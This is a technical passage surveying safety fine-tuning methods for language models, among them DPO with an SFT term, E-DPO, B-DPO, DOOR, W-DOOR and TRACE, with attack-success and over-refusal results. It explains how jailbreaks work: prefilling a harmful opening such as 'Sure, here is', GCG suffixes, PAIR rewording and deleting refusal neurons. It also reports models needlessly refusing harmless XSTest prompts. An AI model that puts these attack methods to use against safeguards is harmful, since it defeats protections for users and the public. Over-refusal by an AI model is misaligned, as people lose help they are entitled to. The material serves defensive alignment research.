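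| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −48.1 | −59.2 |
| DPO with the SFT term | +28.6 | +20.2 |
| DPO on the pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −27.7 | −45.7 |

The figures are average changes in the log probability of the preferred answers in the training data. With the SFT term, this log probability rose instead of falling steeply, as expected from the gradient. However, the filtered data produced the higher refusal rates even though its preferred answers became much less likely, so most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. The SFT term protects the probability of one particular wording of a refusal, while a developer usually cares about refusals in any wording.

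### Where the term came from

Several groups proposed similar additions in 2024, mostly for purposes other than safety. Razin and colleagues credit four of them with adding SFT to a preference loss: Pal and colleagues (DPOP), Xu and colleagues (CPO), Pang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues (RPO). They also mention ORPO, a loss by Hong and colleagues, but leave open whether it suffers from likelihood displacement.

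Pang and colleagues wanted a model to write better chains of reasoning. In their procedure, which they call Iterative RPO, the model generates several solutions to each problem, a check of the final answers sorts these into correct and incorrect, and the model trains on the resulting pairs before the cycle starts again. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to models that flatter their users, writes the loss as

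$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The only difference from the plain sum is the division by $|y_w|$, the number of tokens in the preferred answer. The plain sum gives every token of the preferred answer the weight $\lambda$, whereas dividing by length with $\alpha = 1$ gives each token a weight of 0.05 in a 20-token refusal and 0.005 in a 200-token answer. Short refusals are therefore reinforced more strongly per token than long explanations, and values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ from different papers are not directly comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the combination as a setting in TRL, an open-source training library, with a weight of 1.0 on each loss. How strong the SFT term is at this setting depends on $\beta$ and on how the software averages over tokens.

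Accuracy rose from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent over several rounds, but this gain overstates the effect of the extra term because it also reflects repeatedly generating new data. Pang and colleagues made a more informative comparison between the first round and standard DPO on the same pairs, and concluded that the term was necessary. Under standard DPO, the correct solutions became less likely as training went on. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy* also reports that the combined loss outperformed DPO in its own setting, though neither result concerns jailbreaks.

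*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CPO as adding the standard SFT loss to a contrastive loss that compares the two answers without a frozen reference model. Dropping the reference saves memory but changes where training starts. DPO begins with a gap of zero for every pair. Without a reference, a pair can begin with a large gap in the refusal's favour because a short text has a higher total log probability than a long one. If the refusal starts with a log probability of −10 and the harmful answer with −150, a logistic loss with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the pair a weight of about one in a million. The contrastive loss then contributes almost nothing, and only the SFT term trains the model. How often this happens depends on the lengths of the answers and on whether the loss divides by them.

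### Protection against a mistaken reward

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu et al., 2024) arrives at the combined loss from a different problem, over-optimisation, in which a model learns to produce answers that a learned reward wrongly scores highly. A finite set of comparisons leaves the reward uncertain for answers that the data hardly covers, and training can exploit the resulting errors.

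Their remedy is to choose the model that does best against a deliberately unfavourable reward. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ measure how badly a reward $r$ fits the human comparisons, and let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be a fixed baseline that supplies answers to compare against. The model maximises

$$\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\},$$

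with $y$ drawn from the model and $y_0$ from the baseline. The minimum picks a reward that fits the comparisons well but makes the model look as poor as possible beside the baseline. The constant $\eta$ sets the balance between these two aims.

In the three-answer example, the only pair compares two refusals, so a reward that scores compliance highly fits the data just as well as one that scores it poorly. Ordinary fitting might produce either. Under the unfavourable reward, which scores compliance poorly, a model that shifts towards compliance scores worse relative to a baseline that refuses.

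A few lines of algebra connect this objective to SFT, provided that one may fix the reward first and then choose the best model for it. By the identity behind DPO, the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over that model's own answers, is exactly $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels this term and leaves $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the baseline's answers. The fit to the comparisons becomes the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the remaining objective is to minimise

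$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big].$$

If the baseline gives the preferred answers, the second part is the SFT term with $\lambda = \eta\beta$. The paper's subtitle therefore describes the SFT loss as "implicitly an adversarial regularizer".

This argument gives another reason for the SFT term, one that does not rely on embeddings or on the path that training takes. The protection depends on the baseline answering well, because the term pulls the model towards whatever the baseline does. The argument deals with errors in the reward for answers to the training prompts. It does not cover an attacker who changes the prompt, since a jailbreak may be quite unlike any training prompt.

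### Changing the preference loss instead

Three methods designed for safety leave out the SFT term and alter the preference loss. E-DPO changes what the reference model sees. Its inventors, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, start from the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. That model still gives harmful answers some probability, and a penalty that keeps the trained model close to it preserves them. They therefore rewrite each harmful prompt $x$ into a safer version $x_s$ and show only the reference model the new version:

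$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{E-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\tilde{\rho}_\theta(y_w) - \tilde{\rho}_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \tilde{\rho}_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_s).$$

In the experiments, $x_s$ is the original prompt preceded by a one-sentence instruction to respond in line with community guidelines and ethical standards. Harmless prompts stay as they are.

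Because the reference model is frozen, the new prompt only shifts the gap by a constant for each pair. If the added sentence raises the log-probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer by $m$, E-DPO replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta - m$. With $m = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor in the gradient starts at 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the gap has to grow by 10 more than in DPO before the factor falls to the same value. But the shift strengthens both halves of the gradient equally, so unlike an SFT term, it can't prevent likelihood displacement. For a pair of two refusals, $m$ is probably close to zero and E-DPO hardly differs from DPO.

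Su and colleagues trained a publicly available SFT model on public preference data, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to label the harmful prompts. They then ran eleven kinds of attack, including plain requests:

| Model | Average ASR on HarmBench | Average ASR on 100 AdvBench prompts | MT-Bench score for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

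AdvBench is an older collection of harmful requests, and MT-Bench scores general conversation. On HarmBench, DPO had a slightly lower average ASR than the SFT model, but a higher ASR for five of the eleven attacks. E-DPO had a lower ASR than DPO for all eleven, but the improvement was modest, and more than a third of attacks still succeeded. Adding the safe sentence to the harmless prompts as well made the model less safe, so the method depends on correct labels for the prompts.

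SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a safety offset to DPO, with an extra setting for unsafe prompts. Much like $m$ in E-DPO, a constant offset to the gap can change how long training keeps widening the gap, but not the balance between raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's.

B-DPO does change that balance. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who are not the team behind DOOR, begin with how well a model "comprehends" each answer. They measure this by mutual information, $I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$, the amount by which seeing the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token. They then weight the two log ratios:

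$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\lambda_w\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\lambda_l\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \quad \lambda_l = 2 - \lambda_w.$$

The answer with more mutual information gets less weight, on the theory that the model would otherwise overfit to it. A further factor keeps the overall size of the gradient the same as in DPO. The parameter $\alpha$, which the team set to 1.5, controls how strongly the weights depend on mutual information. These weights are unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the SFT term.

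For unsafe prompts, the safe answers had higher measured mutual information than the unsafe ones. B-DPO therefore tends to weaken the push towards the refusal and strengthen the push away from the harmful answer. If the refusal has twice the mutual information of the harmful answer, the weights are about 0.52 for the refusal and 1.48 for the harmful answer. Adding an SFT term has the opposite effect, because it strengthens the push towards the refusal. Razin and colleagues' analysis of weighted losses implies that a smaller weight on the preferred answer makes likelihood displacement worse, while a larger one acts like an SFT term that weakens as DPO's push weakens.

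Yet B-DPO improved the safety scores. The team trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones. The table gives the share of risky prompts that received a safe answer. GCG here means suffixes optimised on 25 prompts and transferred to the tested model. In the PAIR attack, another language model rewrites the request up to 20 times. Like CPO, SimPO has no reference model, but it also has no SFT term.

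| Model and attack | Before training | DPO | CPO | SimPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, GCG | 97.4% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 85.1% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 77.0% | 65.3% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 46.7% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 75.4% | 90.5% | 16.8% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, PAIR | 58% | 76% | 60% | 52% | 68% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 32% | 72% | 20% | 12% | 78% | 80% |
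| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 44% | 56% | 42% | 52% | 52% | 58% |

B-DPO came first in every row, but some of the leads are small. The PAIR test used 50 prompts, so B-DPO's lead over DPO is two prompts for Qwen, four for Mistral and one for Vicuna. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that the team used without jailbreak text, Qwen scored 92.0 per cent with B-DPO and 84.0 per cent with DPO. It scored 85.3 per cent with just the balancing weights and 86.6 per cent with just the scaling factor, so most of the gain required both. The team also chose $\alpha$ by its effect on StrongREJECT, so that score is somewhat inflated. The team used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so the experiment does not measure over-refusal.

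The result may be compatible with the gradient analysis because each unsafe prompt in this dataset was paired with one safe and one unsafe answer. Such answers differ more than two refusals do, so displacement may have been mild enough to be outweighed by the benefit of training more strongly against the harmful answer. The training curves are not enough to test this explanation, because they show the gap between the answers but not the probability of each.

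CPO, the only method in the comparison with an SFT term, left Mistral and Vicuna more vulnerable to both attacks than they were before training, which is a reason for caution about adding the term. CPO's lack of a reference model is another plausible cause, since SimPO, which also lacks one, did worse than DPO against PAIR on all three models. Testing DPO with an added SFT term would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include it. Su and colleagues' main comparison also omitted it, so their results show that changing the preference loss can beat plain DPO, but not whether it beats the summed loss.

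### One summed loss or two stages

Running SFT before DPO also trains the model on both objectives, but DPO can then undo what SFT taught. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO lowered the probability of the preferred solutions, especially when the model had first been fine-tuned on them, which fits the KL identity described earlier. They concluded that starting from an SFT model did not replace the supervised term.

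The supervised term in a summed loss protects only the preferred answers in the training pairs. If the developer trains on safety pairs without mixing in retain data, the model may lose skills that the pairs don't cover. The SFT stage of a two-stage run can use a much broader set of examples, including ordinary questions, code and conversation.

The choice also affects what a developer has to tune:

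| | SFT, then DPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| Least protected during preference training | The wording and probability of answers learned in the SFT stage | Skills that appear in none of the preferred answers |
| Settings | A learning rate and number of passes for each stage, the SFT data, and β | One learning rate and number of passes, β, λ, and whether to divide by answer length |
| Reference model | Usually the model at the end of SFT | A frozen copy of whichever model training starts from |

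Running SFT and DPO as separate stages lets a developer test the model after SFT and find out which stage caused a problem. In the summed loss, the two terms share one learning rate, so raising $\lambda$ also enlarges the total update, and comparing different values of $\lambda$ partly compares different amounts of training. Developers can also combine the two approaches by running SFT first and keeping an SFT term during DPO. This protects the preferred answers from losing probability in the second stage, but the developer then has to choose every setting in the table.

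## Training the model to refuse part-way through a harmful answer

SFT and DPO both score an answer by its total log probability, so a harmful answer is very unlikely as soon as its first token is. A model might never open with "Sure" but always give harmful instructions after that word. The whole harmful answer then has zero probability, so training has nothing left to correct, yet an attacker who supplies "Sure" still gets the instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) calls this weakness shallow safety alignment and reports it in chat models from Meta and Google.

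### Safety that stops after the opening

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when its answers were made to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned that, in ordinary writing, text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore do well on standard tests by teaching the model little more than to begin its answers differently.

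Researchers fed chat models ready-made harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far the models' predictions differed from those of their base models. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so a chat model that is already several words into a harmful answer continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1 per cent of the time when supplied with the first five tokens of one, and 57.0 per cent of the time when supplied with the first forty. Suffix attacks such as GCG exploit the same weakness by searching for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin with an opening like "Sure, here is".

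Neither SFT nor preference training normally teaches a model to refuse part-way through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer. Once a model that trains on its own answers has learned to refuse, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what would follow one. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ran six attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted where in its answers the model refused. It refused within the first five tokens in 478 answers and later in only two.

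### Recovery examples and Decoupled Refusal Training

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tested is SFT on examples that people would not write. Each one contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $y_l$, and then a refusal $y_w$ that breaks in mid-sentence. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,\, y_{l,\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

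where $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ is the original model's own answer to it. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model does not learn to write them.

Training with 256 such harmful examples and $\alpha = 0.2$ reduced ASR under prefilling to between 2.8 and 4.5 per cent. ASR for GCG fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on HEx-PHI and from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on AdvBench. The improvement was much larger for prefilling, the attack that the training examples imitate, than for GCG. Helpfulness fell only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model going from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

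Yuan and colleagues developed a related method, Decoupled Refusal Training. It also trains refusals after a harmful opening of random length, but adds a second term that practises the switch at every position of the harmful answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,\, y_{l,<k})\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x,\, y_{l,<t})\Big].$$

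In a harmful answer of 300 tokens, the first term trains the model to switch to a refusal at one position, while the second trains it to switch at all 300. The researchers trained the Llama-3-70B base model with each term alone and with both. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three attacks.

| Safety training | Supplied as text to continue | Hidden in code | Reworded by another model (PAIR) |
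|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 25.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Both terms | 4.0% | 21.5% | 24.0% |

Training on refusals after a harmful opening helped greatly against the first attack, which strips out the chat formatting so that the model treats the request as text to complete. It did not help greatly when the attacker hid the request in unfinished code or had another model reword it. In the code attack, the harmful purpose becomes clear only as the model fills in the program, so the model needs to stop at whatever point that happens. DPO on the same safety data lowered ASR for most attacks but not for the code attack, so having the harmful answers in the training data was evidently not enough.

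### The three losses in DOOR

DOOR, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines late refusals with a direct push against harmful answers. Its first loss is close to the one Qi and colleagues used, with $k$ drawn evenly from 1 to a fixed maximum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,\, y_{l,<k})\big].$$

The second loss is negative preference optimisation (NPO). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, devised it for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They took the DPO loss and left out the preferred answer:

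$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

As in DPO, $\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the harmful answer's log ratio. A simpler way to unlearn an answer is to run SFT in reverse, pushing the answer's log probability down with a constant weight of 1, but when Zhao and colleagues tried this, the model's scores on general tests dropped sharply. The gradient of the NPO loss instead weights the downward push by $2\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in their experiments, the weight is about 0.013 once the log probability has fallen by 10.

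The third loss is SFT on retain data, which consists of 400 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The full objective weights the sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$ by $\alpha = 0.2$ and the retain loss by the remaining 0.8.

Leaving aside the harmful openings and the retain data, a DOOR training step moves the parameters in the direction $\mathbf{g}_w - 2\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l))\,\mathbf{g}_l$, where $\mathbf{g}_w$ and $\mathbf{g}_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities. On the first step both weights are 1, so DOOR moves the model in the same direction as DPO and could cause the same likelihood displacement. Once the harmful answer's probability has collapsed, DPO nearly stops training on both answers, whereas DOOR reduces only the weight on the harmful answer. When the harmful answer's log probability has fallen by 10,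 the weight on the refusal is about 75 times the weight on the harmful answer.

### Token weights in W-DOOR

A long refusal contains many words that have little to do with refusing, such as a list of helplines or polite alternatives. W-DOOR, a variant of DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that turn an answer into a refusal. The weight of token $t$ is

$$\omega_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_{w,t} \mid x,\, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x,\, y_{w,<t})}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

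where $\pi^*$ stands for an ideally safe model. No such model exists, so Zhao and colleagues used one trained with DPO, the method they set out to improve. They set $\tau = 5$, which keeps the weights moderate. If the DPO model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 80 and the weight is 2.4. A token that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1.

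The full loss multiplies each refusal token's SFT loss by its weight and applies NPO to the harmful answer one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W-DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[-\omega_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x,\, y_{w,<t}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x,\, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x,\, y_{l,<t})}\Big)\Big].$$

The formula is for an answer without a harmful opening. With one, the opening joins the context of the refusal tokens.

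W-DOOR applies NPO to each token instead of the whole answer, and this change may matter as much as the weights. Suppose each token of a 300-token harmful answer loses 0.1 in log probability. The whole answer has then lost 30, and DOOR almost stops reducing its probability further. Applied to single tokens, NPO still pushes with 97.5 per cent of its initial strength. Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR suppressed the later tokens of harmful answers much better than DOOR did, and they credit the weighting of the refusal tokens. If their code follows the formulas, token-by-token NPO is another possible cause, and the published comparison does not separate the two.

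### Results on Llama-3-8B

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It for 10 epochs, or passes over the data, on 400 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI together with the retain data. For the prefilling test they supplied between 3 and 25 tokens of a harmful answer to SORRY-Bench prompts that they had kept out of training. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. AutoDAN is an attack that, like GCG, optimises the prompt but keeps it readable, and HellaSwag is a test of common-sense text completion. The results for Llama were:

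| Training | ASR, prefilling | ASR, multi-turn | ASR, GCG | ASR, AutoDAN | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 52.1% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 51.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
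| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 21.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 40.4% |

W-DOOR defended best against prefilling and lost almost no general ability, but it barely improved on the original model against multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn success rates are consistent with 94 conversations, in which 49 attacks succeeded against the original model and 42 against W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues observed that W-DOOR resisted attacks better as conversations grew longer, but only 17 of the 94 had more than five turns.

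Representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal representations to block harmful output, failed in only 20 of those conversations but was much weaker against prefilling. Zhao and colleagues downloaded this model ready-made, so the comparison is not on equal data. Its developers had trained it on prompts in the style of HarmBench, the source of the GCG and AutoDAN tests, and had included XSTest in its retain data. Neither fact explains its lead on the multi-turn conversations, which came from SORRY-Bench.

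The team did not adapt any of the attacks to the new defences. They built the suffixes and conversations against the original model, then replayed them against every trained version, keeping the original model's earlier replies in the conversations. An attacker working directly on a trained model could therefore probably reach higher ASRs.

### How much comes from the data

Four of the models in the table form a sequence: the original model, SFT with harmful openings, DOOR and W-DOOR. Each training method in it adds something to the one before, so the differences between neighbours give a rough division of the gains, in percentage points of ASR:

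| Step | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the original model to SFT with harmful openings | −47.6 | −16.4 | −6.2 | −1.0 |
| Adding NPO (DOOR) | −1.6 | −5.0 | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| Adding token weights and token-by-token NPO (W-DOOR) | −2.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −4.2 |

More than nine tenths of the improvement against prefilling came from the SFT step, before any change to the loss. NPO contributed more against the optimised prompts, with about a quarter of the total improvement for GCG and two fifths for AutoDAN. The multi-turn differences are one, two and four conversations, which is too few to rank the steps.

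The SFT step combines further training on refusals with the use of harmful openings. Zhao and colleagues trained each method with and without the openings, and every method resisted prefilling much better with them. DPO gained less from them than SFT did. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned refusal tokens an even lower probability than the original model had, which is likelihood displacement at the point where the refusal should begin. The openings therefore account for most of the gain, but how much a model learns from them also depends on the training loss.

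Other experiments suggest that the openings are not the only way to deepen refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, and also resisted prefilling better.

### Whether longer training avoids needless refusals

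If training cuts a harmful answer after its first few words, those words may still be harmless, in which case the model learns to refuse after harmless text. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a reason for W-DOOR's higher refusal rate on XSTest. They also argue that the problem shrinks with training. On Gemma, W-DOOR's XSTest refusals and its attack success rate under prefilling both fell over the 10 epochs. From this they conclude that there is no clear trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

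The trend over epochs is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares W-DOOR only with its own earlier checkpoints. After the last epoch, W-DOOR still refused more often than the original model (44.0 against 42.2 per cent on Gemma). More training seems to undo only part of the increase that the first epochs cause.

It is also doubtful that these percentages measure over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues describe the test as 350 safe XSTest prompts, but XSTest has only 250 safe ones. Their rates for the two models do not all give whole numbers of refusals out of 350 or 250, but they do for the full set of 450, which includes 200 harmful prompts. If they used the full set, W-DOOR's rise on Llama from 40.9 to 44.0 per cent is 14 extra refusals, some or all of which may have been correct. A fall over the epochs could likewise mean fewer correct refusals.

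Later measurements on harmless prompts alone give far lower starting rates and a clearer increase:

- Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, found that W-DOOR raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts on Gemma-2-2B from 2 to 9 per cent. Untrained Llama-3-8B refused 5 per cent of them, nowhere near 40.9.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with W-DOOR, and its refusals went from 5.48 to 11.75 per cent.

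W-DOOR makes a model refuse more harmless requests than before, and extra epochs have not been shown to remove the increase. Decoupled Refusal Training had a much larger effect. The model refused 64.0 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 18.8 per cent after ordinary safety training. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 XSTest prompts to the training data and tested on the rest, refusals fell to 18.0 per cent, but average ASR rose from 8.8 to 13.2 per cent. Adding borderline examples therefore prevented most of the refusals of harmless prompts with a modest loss of safety, at least for test prompts that closely resembled the added ones.

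### Tests on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the DOOR experiment with the same kind of training data, 10 epochs and newer models, and tested the results with seven multi-turn attacks. In five of these, the attacker adapts to the trained model's replies, which was not possible in Zhao and colleagues' test because it replayed existing conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average ASR was 59.9 per cent before training and 59.3 per cent after W-DOOR. It fell further on two other models, from 62.3 to 53.1 per cent on Gemma-3-1B and from 56.4 to 49.9 per cent on Qwen-3.5-9B. GCG's success rate against the Llama model rose from 18.6 to 25.9 per cent, so the protection against suffixes did not carry over reliably either.

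Their own method, TRACE, trains on the same single requests but reached an average of 27.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Much of its advantage comes from a different way of weighting refusal tokens. In "I cannot help", W-DOOR may give "cannot" a high weight and "I" a low one, although the model has to write "I" first. TRACE lets earlier tokens share the credit. For each token it computes a contrast $r_j$, the log probability under the reference model minus that under a copy whose ability to refuse has been disabled, and then adds up the contrasts from that token onwards:

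$$G_j = r_j + \gamma\,G_{j+1}.$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant tokens count for less. If "I" has a contrast of 2, "cannot" has a contrast of 3 and nothing follows, then with $\gamma = 0.5$ the totals are 3.5 and 3, so "I" now ranks higher. With $\gamma = 0$, where only each token's own contrast counts, average ASR was 43.6 per cent instead of 27.1. W-DOOR's limits on this model therefore did not come from the single-turn data. With TRACE, however, the model also refused 17.2 per cent of safe XSTest prompts. A gentler setting reduced this to 12.2 per cent, about the same as W-DOOR, and raised average ASR only to 31.3 per cent.

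Another team needs to confirm these numbers. Li and colleagues had a stake in how the older methods performed, and their tables give untrained Llama-3.1-8B and untrained Qwen-3.5-27B the same rate on each of the seven multi-turn attacks, which is probably a copying error.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also propose a rival method, but their results for W-DOOR support the same conclusion. Across ten kinds of rewording, such as role-play and appeals to authority, W-DOOR lowered average ASR on Gemma-2-2B from 41.6 to 35.4 per cent. They attribute the remaining weakness to the model's reliance on a small number of neurons, its individual computing units, to refuse requests. An attacker with access to the weights can delete these neurons, and W-DOOR lowered the score of one such attack only from 0.71 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method switches off the most important of these neurons step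 by step during DPO, so that other parts of the model have to learn to refuse, and restores the neurons afterwards. This lowered average ASR for reworded requests to 13.2 per cent and the deletion attack's score to 0.23, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2 to 4 per cent. The training data included 150 harmless XSTest prompts, which probably helped keep the last figure low.

Two further papers start from the same diagnosis. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) trains a model to refuse while randomly suppressing the internal direction associated with refusal. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the resulting Llama-3-8B, average ASR for reworded requests had fallen from 48.3 to 21.8 per cent, but the model refused 48 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for knowledge that the model already has. As a harmful answer grows longer, the model's internal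 state separates it more clearly from a harmless one. This signal is weak in the answer's own tokens, but it becomes strong when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of the answer. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore have recognised the harm but not learned to act on it at that point.

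## Supervised, preference and two-stage training compared on the same data

Even when SFT and DPO start from the same model and use the same prompts and refusals, DPO has extra information because it also trains on the harmful answers. In Zhao and colleagues' DOOR experiment, which came close to this design, the SFT model resisted prefilling better than the DPO model and did about equally well against optimised prompts. Other studies reached quite different results, partly because they differ in many ways besides the loss.

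### SFT and DPO at equal data size

Pant compared SFT, DPO and SFT followed by DPO on OPT-350M, using 160,000 training examples from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. DPO made half as many passes over the data as SFT and used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. Each version was tested on 50 prompts containing "kill", "murder" or "rape" and 50 ordinary ones, with each answer limited to 50 tokens. A reward model scored the answers, and a score threshold was used to classify them as harmless or helpful.

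| Training | Harmless answers to harmful prompts | Helpful answers to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| SFT | 24 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DPO | 18 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 22 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

SFT alone produced harmless answers more often than two-stage training, although the paper's abstract ranks the two-stage model first on every measure. DPO made answers more helpful but slightly less often harmless, whether it was applied to the original model or the SFT model. With 50 prompts, the differences in harmlessness could easily be due to chance, but the gains in helpfulness over the original model are too large for chance to explain.

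OPT-350M has only 350 million parameters, so training it in several ways takes little compute, and it can be used to test whether a sequence of training steps works at all. The results don't establish how well that sequence resists jailbreaks, because OPT-350M had no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome and the test included no jailbreaks. The test also didn't count needless refusals. The reward model gives one score for overall quality, so it may have marked some garbled answers as harmful.

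In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) used larger models whose developers had already trained them to refuse. Each training set had a nominal 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful examples, a quarter were harmful requests with normal spelling, and a quarter were harmful requests with altered spelling. SFT trained the models on refusals written by GPT-4o, and DPO trained them to prefer refusals to harmful answers that an attack had drawn from the same model. To test the models, the researchers ran an attack that tried up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 HarmBench prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. They measured over-refusal with the 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

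| Model | ASR before | ASR, DPO | ASR, SFT | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal, DPO | Over-refusal, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |

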